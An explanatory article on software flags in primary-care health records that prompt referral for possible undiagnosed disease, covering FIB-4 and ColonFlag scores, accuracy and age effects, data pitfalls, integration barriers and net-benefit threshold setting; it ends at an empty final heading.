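# Automated risk flags in health records that prompt referral: alert design, scaling and diagnostic overload

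## What a referral flag is and how it leads to a diagnosis

A referral flag is a mark that software places on a patient's health record when the data there suggest an undiagnosed disease. The software runs in primary care, the general practices and clinics where most people first take a health problem. It uses the age, sex, past diagnoses and, above all, ordinary blood test results that staff have already recorded. The flag gives a clinician a reason to order a further test or refer the patient to a specialist, and the diagnosis is based on the further test, not on the flag. Researchers have tried flags in primary care for several cancers, liver disease and dementia.

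A hypothetical woman of 62 has a yearly blood test because she takes tablets for high blood pressure. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, is low at 10.8 grams per decilitre, and her red cells are smaller than usual. Together these suggest anaemia from a lack of iron, and at her age one possible cause is slow bleeding from a bowel tumour. Her general practitioner (GP) is on leave, and a locum (a stand-in doctor) sees the mildly low figure among dozens of other results and files it without comment. Ten weeks later, software going through the practice's records overnight finds the low haemoglobin with no bowel examination or referral after it, and flags her.

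### From the blood test to the diagnosis

The British Medical Association represents doctors in the UK. Under its *Acting upon electronic test results* (2024), the clinician who orders a test should expect to act on the result. That arrangement can fail when the clinician is away. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects general practices in England, expects a practice to have a system for results that arrive while a clinician is away or after a short-term locum has left. It also expects staff to check that patients attend their tests and to notice when a result never comes back. Patients who have several tests at once are at greater risk of a missed result, because the results may arrive on different days and somebody may act on one and overlook another.

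The volume of tests alone makes some missed results likely. *Communicating blood test results in primary care* (Nankervis, Huntley and colleagues, 2025) reports around 14 tests per person per year in England and Wales. It also cites an earlier review in which 6.8% to 61.9% of laboratory tests in US settings had no follow-up, a range too wide to estimate the rate at any one practice. That review found no relevant UK research.

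The software works from the electronic health record, a practice's digital file of each patient's consultations, prescriptions, diagnoses and test results. Software that uses this record to advise a clinician about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Chima, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes Future Health Today, a tool that 21 Australian practices used to look for possible undiagnosed cancer. Its algorithms run each night on the practice's own data and pick out patients with signs of iron deficiency or anaemia, a raised platelet count, or a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. When a GP or nurse next opens one of these patients' records, a prompt appears with a recommendation, such as a review of symptoms or a suitable investigation.

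The algorithm uses only what is in the record, so if the woman had a colonoscopy at a private hospital and nobody entered it, her flag is a mistake. The flag is also separate from the alert, the message that tells a clinician about it. In a system like the Australian one, the flag exists from the night the algorithm runs, but the alert appears on screen only when somebody opens the record. If she feels well and has no appointment until her next yearly test, that could be months later. Future Health Today also had a web page where a practice could list all its flagged patients, but someone had to find time to look at it.

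In many health systems, patients cannot go straight to a hospital specialist, so the GP acts as gatekeeper and decides whom to refer. A GP who sees the alert has to judge whether it makes sense, phone the woman, ask about bleeding, weight loss and diet, and probably measure her ferritin, a protein whose blood level reflects the body's iron stores. The GP may also dismiss the alert, or assume that whoever ordered the test is dealing with it. The BMA warns that results sent automatically to doctors who did not order them "can blur the lines of clinical responsibility", and an alert about a colleague's patient raises a similar problem. Since November 2023, practices in England have had to give adults online access to their records, including test results, so the woman may have seen the low figure weeks before anyone explained it to her. CQC nevertheless tells practices not to rely on patients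 to call about a result that needs action.

If the GP decides to refer, the next steps happen outside the practice. *Mapping the literature on improving primary-to-secondary care referrals* (Björkman, Rejler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies and found failures at every stage of a referral. GPs refer late, or defensively. Their letters leave out the history or test results that the specialist needs. Referrals go missing between computer systems that do not connect, waits are long, and the specialist's findings come back late or not at all. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, so it lists the ways referrals fail but does not measure how often they do. GPs know about these failures and try to work around them. *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed* (2024), a study of real consultations, describes one GP who told a patient to contact the surgery if the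 letter for an urgent cancer appointment did not arrive. Another, whose patient's hospital results had never reached the practice, ordered the test again and asked the patient to bring a copy in person.

The hospital then has to offer the woman a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and she has to accept and attend. This confirmatory test establishes whether a flagged patient has the disease. It can be more invasive and expensive than a blood count, but HealthKnowledge's *Differences between screening and diagnostic tests and case finding*, part of an online public health textbook, justifies the cost of such tests by the definite answer they give. For suspected scarring of the liver, the equivalent might be a scan that measures how stiff the organ is. If the endoscopist sees a growth, a pathologist examines a sample to make the diagnosis. If the bowel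 is clear, the woman does not have bowel cancer, but her GP still has to find out why she is anaemic.

Either answer has to get back to the practice. According to the Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024), in between a third and a half of US referrals the patient never completes the loop from GP to specialist and back. Under the BMA's rule, whoever requests a hospital test must make sure that someone acts on the result, unless another doctor has agreed beforehand to take this on. The BMA restated the rule in *Duty of care when test results and drugs are ordered* (2024) because hospital doctors in some areas had been telling GPs to chase the results of tests the hospital had ordered.

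### Rules, formulas and machine-learning models

Most of the data behind a flag are biomarkers. *The BEST Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process in the body, a disease process or a response to treatment. Examples include haemoglobin and patterns in a heart tracing. Tiredness is not a biomarker because it is something the patient feels, and software can use it only if someone has typed it into the record.

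The simplest flag is a rule that finds abnormal results nobody has followed up. The hypothetical woman meets one that Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) applied to the records of the US health system for military veterans in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*. It looks for patients aged 40 to 75 with a haemoglobin of 11 grams per decilitre or less, small red cells and no normal ferritin result, then checks whether a colonoscopy or a referral to a bowel specialist followed within 60 days. It excludes people for whom a flag would be pointless, such as those who had a colonoscopy in the previous three years or have a terminal illness. At the average veterans' facility between 2006 and 2019, 56% of these anaemia results had no timely follow-up on record. The true share was probably lower, because earlier checks of such rules against full medical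 records found that only 56% to 82% of flags were correct, meaning that follow-up really was missing, not that the patient had cancer.

A formula that combines several results into one number can pick up patients whom a rule based on a single result would miss. FIB-4, for instance, estimates the likelihood of advanced liver scarring from age, platelet count and two liver enzymes, none of which needs to look alarming alone.

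Machine-learning models go further than a short formula by searching large sets of past records for patterns that preceded a diagnosis. ColonFlag does this for colorectal cancer, using age, sex and 20 components of the blood count. A bowel tumour can lose small amounts of blood long before the patient is anaemic, and Putri, Sujana and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficacy of ColonFlag as a Complete Blood Count-Based Machine Learning Algorithm* that this can shift a blood count slightly in people with no apparent anaemia. If the woman's haemoglobin had fallen from 13.9 to 12.4 over the three years before her test, every result would have been normal, and no rule about abnormal results would have flagged her.

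There is no sharp border between formulas and machine learning. *The use of blood test trends in cancer detection* (2026) reviews 26 studies of models that use changes across repeated blood tests, and their developers used both conventional statistics and machine learning. For a GP, the important difference is whether anyone can check the result. A GP can check a rule by looking at the record and a formula with a calculator. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting prediction models, that machine-learning models typically do not reduce to a simple equation, and that sometimes even the data they use remain unclear.

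### How often a flag is right

Four measures describe the accuracy of any flag, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) gives the standard definitions. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test, or here the flag, identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it matters most to a GP responding to an alert, who does not yet know whether the patient is ill.

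Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the quality of the algorithm. When a disease is rare, even a small error rate among the many healthy people can produce more false flags than true ones. Virdee, Birks and colleagues (2026), in *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)*, tested a model on the English primary-care records of almost three million men aged 40 or over, of whom 0.4% were diagnosed with colorectal cancer about two years after their blood count. Among the 1% of men with the highest scores, 1.5% were diagnosed, which is more than three times the average but still means that more than 98 in every 100 were not. The researchers deliberately made the task harder by excluding blood counts from the last two years before diagnosis, when the signs are strongest.

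A single biomarker can be a more useful flag if it is linked to many diseases. PC4's *Clinical relevance of thrombocytosis in primary care* summarises a study of nearly 40,000 English patients in which 11.6% of men and 6.2% of women with a raised platelet count had cancer, against 4.1% and 2.2% of those with a normal count. But the GP still has to decide where to look for a possible cancer.

### Present disease, future disease and screening

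Collins and colleagues distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a condition is present now, from prognostic models, such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, which estimate the chance of a future event. If a flag suggests that a patient has bowel cancer today, a colonoscopy can confirm or refute it within weeks. No test can refute a forecast that she may have a heart attack in the coming years, and the sensible response is prevention. Some models do not fit neatly into either category. Virdee and colleagues call theirs diagnostic although it estimates a two-year risk. That is reasonable if the tumour is already growing when the blood count changes, but a clear colonoscopy on the day of the flag would not prove the estimate wrong.

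Flags also only partly resemble screening. HealthKnowledge uses the term case-finding for a systematic search for people at risk who have not come forward, such as a search of GP records for patients over 50 with obesity who are missing from the register of people at risk of heart disease. A nightly search of a practice's records is case-finding in this sense. Organised screening is similar but involves much more. The UK National Screening Committee's *Explaining targeted screening* (2026) lists a clearly defined eligible group, regular invitations to everyone in it, and a pathway with quality checks from invitation to treatment. When a clinician notices a risk during routine care and offers a test, the committee counts that as clinical care, which lacks these features.

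The UK National Screening Committee's *Why screening is not the answer to inconsistently applied clinical guidance* (2026) argues that clinical care can be treated more lightly than screening because patients have symptoms or some other reason to worry, which makes a positive result more likely to be true, and because they can discuss the choice with a clinician. Only the second reason applies to the woman with the blood-pressure tablets. She had no symptoms and didn't ask anyone to look for cancer, so her chance of a false alarm is closer to that of someone invited for screening. A screening programme would also check that she gets safely to the end of the pathway, but here nobody has to. The committee suggests that ordinary clinical services adopt some features of screening programmes, such as accurate lists of who should receive care and records of who was invited, who attended and what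 happened to them. Flagging software could supply some of these if a practice set it up to do so.

### What a flag costs

The case for flags is strongest where late diagnosis is common and has serious consequences. Virdee and colleagues report that five-year survival from colorectal cancer in the UK is 90% when doctors find it at stage I and 10% at stage IV, and that about 55% of cases with a recorded stage are already late when diagnosed. These figures are a reason to search the test results that the health service already holds. They cannot be used to estimate how many lives a flag would save, because a cancer found a few months earlier may still be at the same stage.

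Every flag also creates work. Someone has to read the alert, open the record, phone the patient and write the letter, and then a hospital has to provide the confirmatory test. Referrals for suspected colorectal cancer already far outnumber the cancers found, and Virdee and colleagues describe significant pressure on colonoscopy services as a result. A flag that finds one missed cancer and sends dozens of healthy people for colonoscopy adds to that pressure.

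Authorities disagree on whether screening tests should favour sensitivity or specificity. According to HealthKnowledge, screening tests generally favour sensitivity, to avoid missing disease, and rely on the confirmatory test to rule out false positives. For a healthy population in which the disease is rare, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group prefers high specificity, because false positives lead to unnecessary procedures and distress. HealthKnowledge's approach depends on having enough capacity to give the extra patients a confirmatory test. That is a fair assumption if the next step is a second blood test at the same practice, but much less safe for colonoscopy, where a healthy person with a false flag may be ahead of someone with symptoms in the same queue.

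## How a risk score is calculated from a patient's record

Before a flag can put anyone in a colonoscopy queue, software has to turn a patient's record into a number. For FIB-4, the liver formula, the calculation is short:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are enzymes that leak into the blood from damaged liver cells. Age is in years, the enzymes are in units per litre and the platelet count is in billions per litre. As scarring advances, AST tends to rise relative to ALT and platelets tend to fall, and both changes raise the score.

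Suppose the 62-year-old woman who takes blood-pressure tablets has an AST of 45, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 200. Multiplying 62 by 45 gives 2,790. The square root of 36 is 6, and 6 times 200 is 1,200. Her score is 2,790 divided by 1,200, or about 2.33.

### From stored data to a score

Software first has to find those values in the record. A record system keeps each blood result as a row with a test code, a number, a unit and a date, and the software usually takes the latest row for each code. If the GP ordered the woman's liver enzymes in March and her blood count in June, the developers need a rule for whether the results can be used together. Researchers have chosen different rules. In a study of FIB-4 in 20,556 US primary-care patients, reported by the medical news outlet MDedge, researchers allowed a two-month window for the platelet count. In Belgium and the Netherlands, Heyens,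 van Malde and colleagues (2025), in *Is FIB-4 the right tool for screening for liver fibrosis?*, filled gaps with laboratory results from up to six months either side of a liver scan.

The US researchers also left out anyone with an AST or ALT of 500 or more. Levels that high usually mean a sudden injury such as acute hepatitis, so a formula meant to detect slow scarring would give a misleading result.

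The program also needs to check units. Some laboratories report liver enzymes in microkatals per litre, and one microkatal equals 60 of the usual units. The woman's AST would then appear as 0.75 and her ALT as 0.60, and a program that ignored the unit column would give her a FIB-4 of 0.30. That score is believable for a healthy young adult, so she would get no flag and probably nobody would notice the mistake. Her haemoglobin of 10.8 grams per decilitre is the same as 108 grams per litre, and confusing those units would produce a value no living patient could have, which a check for impossible values would catch. Only a check of the unit itself would catch the enzyme error.

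Often a value needed for the score is missing. Some laboratories include ALT in their standard liver panel but not AST, and FIB-4 can't be calculated without AST. In a study assessing the score, Heyens and colleagues lacked at least one input for 16.8% of their 563 participants. Software can leave such patients without a score, use an older result, or fill the gap with an estimate. ColonFlag, the machine-learning model for colorectal cancer, estimates some missing values. According to Hilsden, Heitman and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of findings at screening colonoscopy using a machine learning algorithm*, it needs haemoglobin and five red-cell measurements, but if the platelets or white cells are missing it uses the average for the patient's age and sex. This probably did little harm in their Canadian sample, where fewer than 2% of those values were missing. Using an average platelet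 count would be a bad idea in FIB-4, because it would hide the low count that can accompany advanced scarring.

Developers also choose when the calculation runs. Future Health Today, the Australian tool, runs every night. A weekly run puts less load on the system and delays a flag by a few days, which hardly matters for a disease that develops over decades. The calculation can also run when a test result arrives. *Prospective screening of liver fibrosis in a primary care cohort* (Halfon, Ansaldi and colleagues) describes a project in Marseille that calculated FIB-4 systematically on routine results. The doctor then receives the score while the blood test is still recent, but the score stays the same until the next test, even if someone corrects the record in the meantime. A scheduled run picks up corrections, but it can also produce a new flag when only the patient's age has changed.

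### The FIB-4 cut-offs and the effect of age

Doctors interpret FIB-4 with published cut-offs, which a service can use as its flag thresholds. Below 1.3, advanced scarring is unlikely. Above 2.67, it is likely enough to justify further assessment. A score in between is inconclusive, and the usual next step is a scan of liver stiffness. For people over 65, the lower cut-off is 2.0. The woman's score of 2.33 is in the middle band.

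A 35-year-old man with the same blood results scores 1.31, which also puts him in the middle band, but a year earlier he would have been just below it. With these results, each year of age adds 0.0375 to the score. If the woman's enzyme levels and platelet count never change, she will pass 2.67 at 72.

Age belongs in the FIB-4 formula because scarring takes years to develop, but the score also rises with age in people who have little or no scarring. Åsberg, Hov and Løfblad (2025), in *Age distorts the interpretation of FIB-4*, reanalysed data from 540 patients with fatty liver disease whose biopsies showed either advanced scarring or none beyond an early stage. The average score rose with age in both groups, so a given FIB-4 value was weaker evidence of advanced scarring in a patient of 65 than in one of 50 or 35.

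Their reanalysis also shows that age can make a score look better than it is. The usual measure of how well a score ranks patients is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), or C statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. FIB-4 had an AUROC of 0.79 by the conventional calculation and 0.73 when the calculation took account of age.

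Using FIB-4 cut-offs can greatly increase referrals in an older population. *Distribution of FIB-4 index in the general population* reports that, among Japanese people with fatty liver who attended health checks, 58.1% of those in their sixties and 88.1% of those aged 70 or over scored at least 1.3. In *Role of FIB-4 for reassessment of hepatic fibrosis burden in referral center*, the median score among 1,068 patients at a referral centre was 1.6 for those under 65 and 2.93 for older patients. More than half of the older group therefore scored above the upper cut-off of 2.67, but only 23.6% had advanced scarring, compared with 17.2% of the younger patients.

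The cut-off of 2.0 for older people only partly corrects for age. McPherson, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Age as a Confounding Factor for the Accurate Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, found that the ordinary cut-off produced too many false positives from the age of 65. Raising it to 2.0 brought specificity to 70%, with a sensitivity of 77%, so three in ten older patients without advanced scarring would still score above it. According to *Risk stratification of MASLD/MASH in type 2 diabetes*, which sets out a care pathway for diabetes clinics, FIB-4 may also be less accurate in younger adults. A young person with scarring can have a low score because the score rises with age.

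### ColonFlag and how much of its accuracy is age

Medial EarlySign, an Israeli company, built ColonFlag from many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient's age, sex and blood count, such as whether haemoglobin is below a certain level. The model also uses earlier blood counts if the patient has any. It produces a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean higher risk, but the score is not an estimate of the patient's percentage chance of having cancer.

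Researchers have tested ColonFlag on patient records in several countries. Of the ten studies that Putri and colleagues reviewed, two from the US and two from the UK are the most informative about age. One of the UK studies is *Early detection of colorectal cancer using symptoms and the ColonFlag* (Holt, Virdee and colleagues, 2023).

| Patients | Time from blood count to diagnosis | AUROC of ColonFlag | Comparison with age |
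|---|---|---|---|
| US, north-west, 17,095 | Up to 12 months | 0.80 | 0.73 for age alone |
| US, northern California, 308,721 | Up to 12 months | 0.78 | 0.65 for age alone |
| UK, first study, 2.5 million | 18 to 24 months | 0.776 | 0.583 against people of the same age |
| UK, second study, about 400,000 | 18 to 24 months | 0.736 | 0.725 for age and sex alone; 0.536 against people of the same age |

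In the last row, age and sex alone ranked patients almost as well as ColonFlag did. Holt and colleagues then compared each person with cancer with 100 people of the same age and sex, so that age could no longer help, and the AUROC dropped to 0.536. The Californian result is better partly because the study covered only people aged 50 to 75, a narrower range in which age is less predictive, and partly because the diagnoses came sooner after the blood test. In the age-matched UK comparison, the blood count was also more useful close to diagnosis, with an AUROC of about 0.62 in the last six months.

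Holt and colleagues found that the scores of people with cancer began to rise above those of other people three to four years before diagnosis. Until about 18 months before diagnosis, people with cancer reported hardly more symptoms than anyone else, except for rectal bleeding. The early rise in the average score is of limited use to a GP, however, because the difference between the groups is small at that stage and most individual scores overlap.

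Holt and colleagues argue that a model of cancer risk should include age. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the people most likely to have cancer. But a health service already knows everyone's age, and the English bowel screening programme already uses it to decide whom to invite. A flag adds the information in the blood count, whose contribution almost disappeared in the comparison by age.

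An AUROC also covers the whole range of scores, whereas a flag goes only to people at the top. Of the 2,379 UK patients with a score of 99.8 or more, doctors diagnosed colorectal cancer in 237, or 10%, within two years. The share was 12.5% among patients with recorded symptoms and 5.0% among those without. This is a high yield, and the 237 cases were about a tenth of all the cancers in the whole UK group. Very few of them were found only 18 to 24 months after the blood test, and among high scorers without symptoms the share diagnosed in that period was 0.2%. So a very high score mostly picked out people whose diagnosis was less than 18 months away, which could still be a worthwhile head start but is much less than three or four years.

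The model can also give a high score to someone whose blood count looks normal, as in the earlier example of a haemoglobin that drifts from 13.9 to 12.4. Only 1,671 of more than 1.6 million blood counts with every value in the normal range scored above 99.8. Of the patients with those scores, 53 (about 3%) were diagnosed with colorectal cancer within three years.

The Canadian study by Hilsden and colleagues had an advantage over the others because everyone in it had a screening colonoscopy. A study that relies on later diagnoses counts people with undiscovered tumours as healthy. Among 17,676 people aged 50 to 75 without symptoms, the endoscopists found 60 cancers and 1,014 high-risk polyps, growths that may turn into cancer. The threshold was set to flag 5% of people without these growths. At that threshold, the odds of a flag were 5.1 times as high for people with cancer as for people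 with a clear colonoscopy, and twice as high for people with high-risk polyps. The estimate for cancer is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 8.9, because it rests on 60 cases. The flag found 8.1% of cancers and high-risk polyps combined, compared with the 5% that random flags would have found. Hilsden and colleagues, one of whom worked for Medial EarlySign, conclude that ColonFlag cannot replace colonoscopy or a stool test but might help to persuade people who have skipped screening.

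### Models that use more of the record

If the blood count provides only modest information, a model can add other data. ACP Gastroenterology's *Adding factors to FIB-4 improves early identification of patients* (2024) describes a model that estimates liver cancer risk from FIB-4, diabetes and other items in the record. Its AUROC was 0.83, against 0.79 for FIB-4 alone. At a threshold of 3.25, FIB-4 flagged 5% of patients, with 28 false positives for each true positive. The new model flagged 4.7%, with 23 false positives for each true positive. FIB-4 remained its most important input.

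ColAI, described in *Identifying Patients at High Risk for Colorectal Carcinoma* (Ahuja, Meng and Shaukat, 2026), uses a year of data on each patient, including the latest blood count, a panel of blood chemistry tests, diagnosis codes and medicines. It applies a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A penalty during training pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Ahuja and colleagues trained the model on 87,825 screening colonoscopies at NYU Langone, a health system in New York, and tested it on another 21,957. The AUROC was 0.93 for colorectal cancer and 0.98 for cancer or an advanced polyp.

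Those figures are remarkable compared with ColonFlag's. The second is also odd, because polyps that have not become cancer ought to be harder to detect from a record than cancer, and ColonFlag barely detected them in Canada. A diagnosis code can reveal the outcome to a model if staff enter it as a result of the colonoscopy, or because of an earlier finding that led to it. It is unclear whether that happened with ColAI. Performance held up across NYU Langone's hospitals and over time. Ahuja and colleagues take this as a sign that it will hold up elsewhere, but hospitals in one system probably share record software and coding habits. A test in an unrelated health system would be much stronger evidence.

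Others have tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which need no separate training for each disease. Zeng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCO 2026*, present TrajOnco, a system from the US health-data company Truveta. Several copies of a language model each process part of the patient's history and save what seems relevant. Another copy combines these notes into a summary, an explanation and a risk score from 1 to 10 for each cancer. The researchers tested the system on 15 cancers, with 500 patients for each and an equal number of comparison patients of the same sex and ten-year age group. It used only data from at least a year before diagnosis.

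TrajOnco's AUROC ranged from 0.80 for liver cancer down to 0.64 for colorectal cancer. For lung cancer it was 0.79, against 0.80 for a conventional machine-learning model trained for the purpose. These figures are lower than ColAI's, but TrajOnco may not be less accurate, because its comparison group was of similar age to the cancer patients. A fairer comparison is with ColonFlag, which scored about 0.56 in people of the same age, using blood tests from 12 to 18 months before diagnosis. Even then, the patients came from different countries and the age matching was looser, so the two figures show at most that a longer history probably improves prediction. Half of the people in the test had cancer, far more than on a GP's list, so the study cannot give a positive predictive value for ordinary practice. The test also used only coded data and test results, not doctors' notes, which language models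 are well suited to reading.

### How record data mislead

Doctors write much of what they know about a patient in the notes. *Piloting a Clinical Decision Support System for Unintended Weight Loss* (2026) describes a trial in five Australian practices of a Future Health Today module that looks for patients with unintended weight loss, a possible sign of cancer. The module searched for relevant terms in the structured parts of the record, such as the reason for a visit or the diagnosis, and excluded people with signs of deliberate weight loss, such as a prescription for weight-loss medicine. It did not use measured weights to find patients, because Australian GPs seldom record them. When the researchers read the full records of 60 flagged patients, they found that 36 had lost weight unintentionally.

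Most of the other flagged patients were trying to lose weight. Their GPs had recorded this in free text, which the software could not read. Across all 60 patients, the notes showed whether the weight loss was intentional in 98% of cases, but a structured field did so in only 20%. Patients flagged by mistake because they were losing weight deliberately had a median age of 44 and were mostly women, while those with unintended loss had a median age of 68.5. Some of the names on the list puzzled staff, and one remarked that "some of them had only ever had one weight recorded". Three of the four patients with cancer should not have been on the list, since their diagnoses predated the visit and the module was supposed to exclude recent cancers.

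Five practices and 60 patients are too few for a precise error rate, and a blood-test flag would not fail in quite this way, because a platelet count is always a number in a field. But blood-test flags have a similar problem, because software can score only people who have had the test. In the Canadian study, 10,009 of 27,685 otherwise eligible people were excluded because they had no blood count from the previous year. The UK data included too few men between 40 and 60, presumably because they have fewer blood tests. Men who avoid the doctor may be the people a search of records should find, but the search misses them and keeps no record of having done so.

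Patients who do have tests are not a random selection either. Holt and colleagues point out that UK doctors mostly order a blood count to answer a clinical question, whereas in Israel it is more often a routine check. A UK patient with a recent blood count is therefore more likely to be ill than one without. If a practice later began testing everyone over 50, patients with the same score would be healthier on average, and a smaller share of flags would be correct. A model that uses diagnosis codes and medicines has a similar weakness, since it may partly measure how often a patient sees a doctor.

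### Moving a score to a new population

In a new population, a score may rank patients less accurately, or it may rank them well but give the wrong probabilities. Agreement between predicted and actual risk is called calibration. If a model estimates a 2% risk for each of 1,000 patients and about 20 of them have the disease, it is well calibrated at that risk level.

In a hypothetical example, a model trained in a liver clinic, where 20 in 100 patients have advanced scarring, gives a patient a 50% chance of having it. In general practice, where perhaps 2 in 100 have it, the same test results would imply a chance of about 7.5%, provided the disease affects the blood in the same way in both places. A GP who believed the original figure would refer far too many people. Developers can correct this by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its output with data from the place where it will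 be used. ColonFlag gives no probability to correct, but a service still has to work out locally how many people each score would flag. Hilsden and colleagues did this by converting the scores into percentiles of their own patients.

According to *Simple Clinical Prediction Rules for Identifying Significant Liver Fibrosis*, FIB-4's developers designed it in 2006 for people with both HIV and hepatitis C, with cut-offs of 1.45 and 3.25. The 1.3 cut-off came later, for fatty liver disease. Heyens and colleagues compared FIB-4 with liver stiffness scans in Belgian and Dutch practices and found only slight agreement. Among people aged 65 or under, a score of 1.3 or more identified 40.6% of those whose scan suggested significant scarring. Among older people, the 2.0 cut-off identified 27.0%, far below the 77% that McPherson and colleagues had reported.

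Some of that gap arises because McPherson and colleagues were looking for advanced scarring, while Heyens and colleagues also counted a milder stage and relied on a scan, which can be wrong. Still, the milder stage matters to patients, and the flags would run in general practice. In the younger group, a low score added little information, since 91.8% of people below 1.3 had no significant scarring on the scan, compared with about 89% of the whole group. Heyens and colleagues worked out a new cut-off of 1.72 for older people and tested it on patients in Turkey and on Belgian hospital patients with diabetes. It found more cases than the 2.0 cut-off but produced more false positives.

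### Connecting a score to record systems

Even an accurate risk score may go unused if GPs have to enter the data by hand. In *Enabling digital multifactorial risk assessment in primary care*, Taylor, Peek and colleagues (2026) gathered 12 earlier reviews of the barriers to using risk tools in primary care. The most common barrier, found in 11 of the reviews, was poor integration with health records and daily work. Clinicians considered manual entry slow and prone to error.

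To connect a model to one record system, the vendor has to allow the model to read the data, and someone has to match the codes for each test, diagnosis and medicine to the model's inputs, because two systems may store the same AST result under different codes. The score then has to go back into the record, where a GP will see it and the practice can note what it did. The weight-loss module lacked this last part. Future Health Today could not add reminders or actions to the practices' own record software or send messages through their usual system, and some staff kept track of patients in spreadsheets. At the first practice, a fault also stopped the tool from saving the staff's decisions, so every patient they had dealt with stayed on the list as awaiting action.

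Much of this work must be repeated for each new vendor. Linking ten tools separately to four record systems takes 40 links, and any of them may break when either side updates its software. With one standard interface, each tool and each system would need only one link, 14 in total. This is why Taylor and colleagues recommend standard terminologies, shared sets of codes that mean the same thing in every system. THIS Institute's *Bringing modern risk-prediction tools into primary care* describes a workshop in which 22 experts compared five technical routes, from custom-built software to a shared system of reusable tools. In England a practice cannot choose a route on its own, because other NHS organisations buy its IT systems.

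The PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026), a September briefing on the same project, reports that few tools reach clinical practice and that nobody systematically evaluates those that do. It sets out four conditions for change. Tool developers and record vendors should work together from the start. The NHS should provide shared infrastructure, such as a library of tools that GPs can open from their own software. Regulators should make clear what evidence they expect from real use. Manufacturers should not bear all the risk of developing a tool, and developers should know when and how they will be paid. The foundation thinks these have to happen together, since no single organisation can bring about all four.

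These recommendations draw on earlier reviews and the opinions of a small group of experts, so they are better evidence of the obstacles than of what would work. The PHG Foundation also says that plenty of good tools exist and that the obstacles are mainly technical and structural, but this may overrate the tools. The five Australian practices had had Future Health Today installed for at least a year, and 24 of the 60 patients on its weight-loss lists still did not belong there.

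## Where to set the threshold for a flag

Someone has to choose the risk score at which a patient is flagged. Lowering this threshold finds more of the people who have the disease but also sends more healthy people for tests.

Suppose a group of practices scores 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have undiagnosed bowel cancer. That is a higher share than most practices would see, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Threshold A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 80 of the people with cancer and 990 of the 9,900 without it, so 7.5% of the 1,070 people flagged have cancer. Threshold B is a higher cut-off on the same score, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 248 people, of whom 50, or 20%, have cancer.

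Moving from B to A finds 30 more cancers and requires 822 more colonoscopies, or about 27 for each extra cancer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad missing a cancer is compared with giving a healthy person a colonoscopy.

### Net benefit

That comparison of harms gives a level of risk, p, above which a patient should have the test. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of someone who thinks missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. For this person, p is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A p of 3% implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as harmful (97/3). *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes p as the point at which the decision maker would be indifferent between acting and doing nothing.

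Net benefit uses p to put found cancers and unnecessary tests on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

A threshold's net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p), where TP and FP are the numbers of flagged patients with and without cancer, n is the number of patients scored, and p is the lowest risk of cancer that justifies a colonoscopy. If p is 3%, p/(1 − p) is about 0.031, so 32 unnecessary colonoscopies offset the benefit of finding one cancer. Threshold A has a net benefit of 0.0080 − 0.0031 = 0.0049, and threshold B has 0.0050 − 0.0006 = 0.0044. If there are enough colonoscopies for every flagged patient, A is better. Among the 10,000 patients, its net benefit is equivalent to finding 49 cancers with no unnecessary colonoscopies, compared with 44 for B.

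The answer can change with p. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of p, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that these plots commonly include lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| p | Unnecessary tests worth one found cancer | Threshold A | Threshold B | Colonoscopy for all 10,000 |
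|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0070 | 0.0048 | 0 |
| 3% | 32 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 | −0.0206 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0028 | 0.0040 | −0.0421 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.0030 | 0.0028 | −0.1000 |

The two thresholds do equally well at a p of about 3.65%, which is also the share of the extra 822 patients who have cancer. A's positive predictive value is higher, at 7.5%, because it also counts the higher-risk people whom B would flag anyway. A service deciding whether to lower its threshold should look at the risk among the patients it would add.

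People who disagree about p may still agree about the threshold. A is better than B whether p is 1% or 3%, so a committee split between those two values could choose A. According to *The continuous net benefit* (2024), a common reason for looking at a range of values is that people weigh the outcomes differently and have different best thresholds.

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, whether the cancer was found in time to cure it, found a month earlier to no effect, or overdiagnosed, meaning that it would never have harmed the patient. The calculation for A also assumes that all 1,070 people can have a colonoscopy.

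### When there are too few tests

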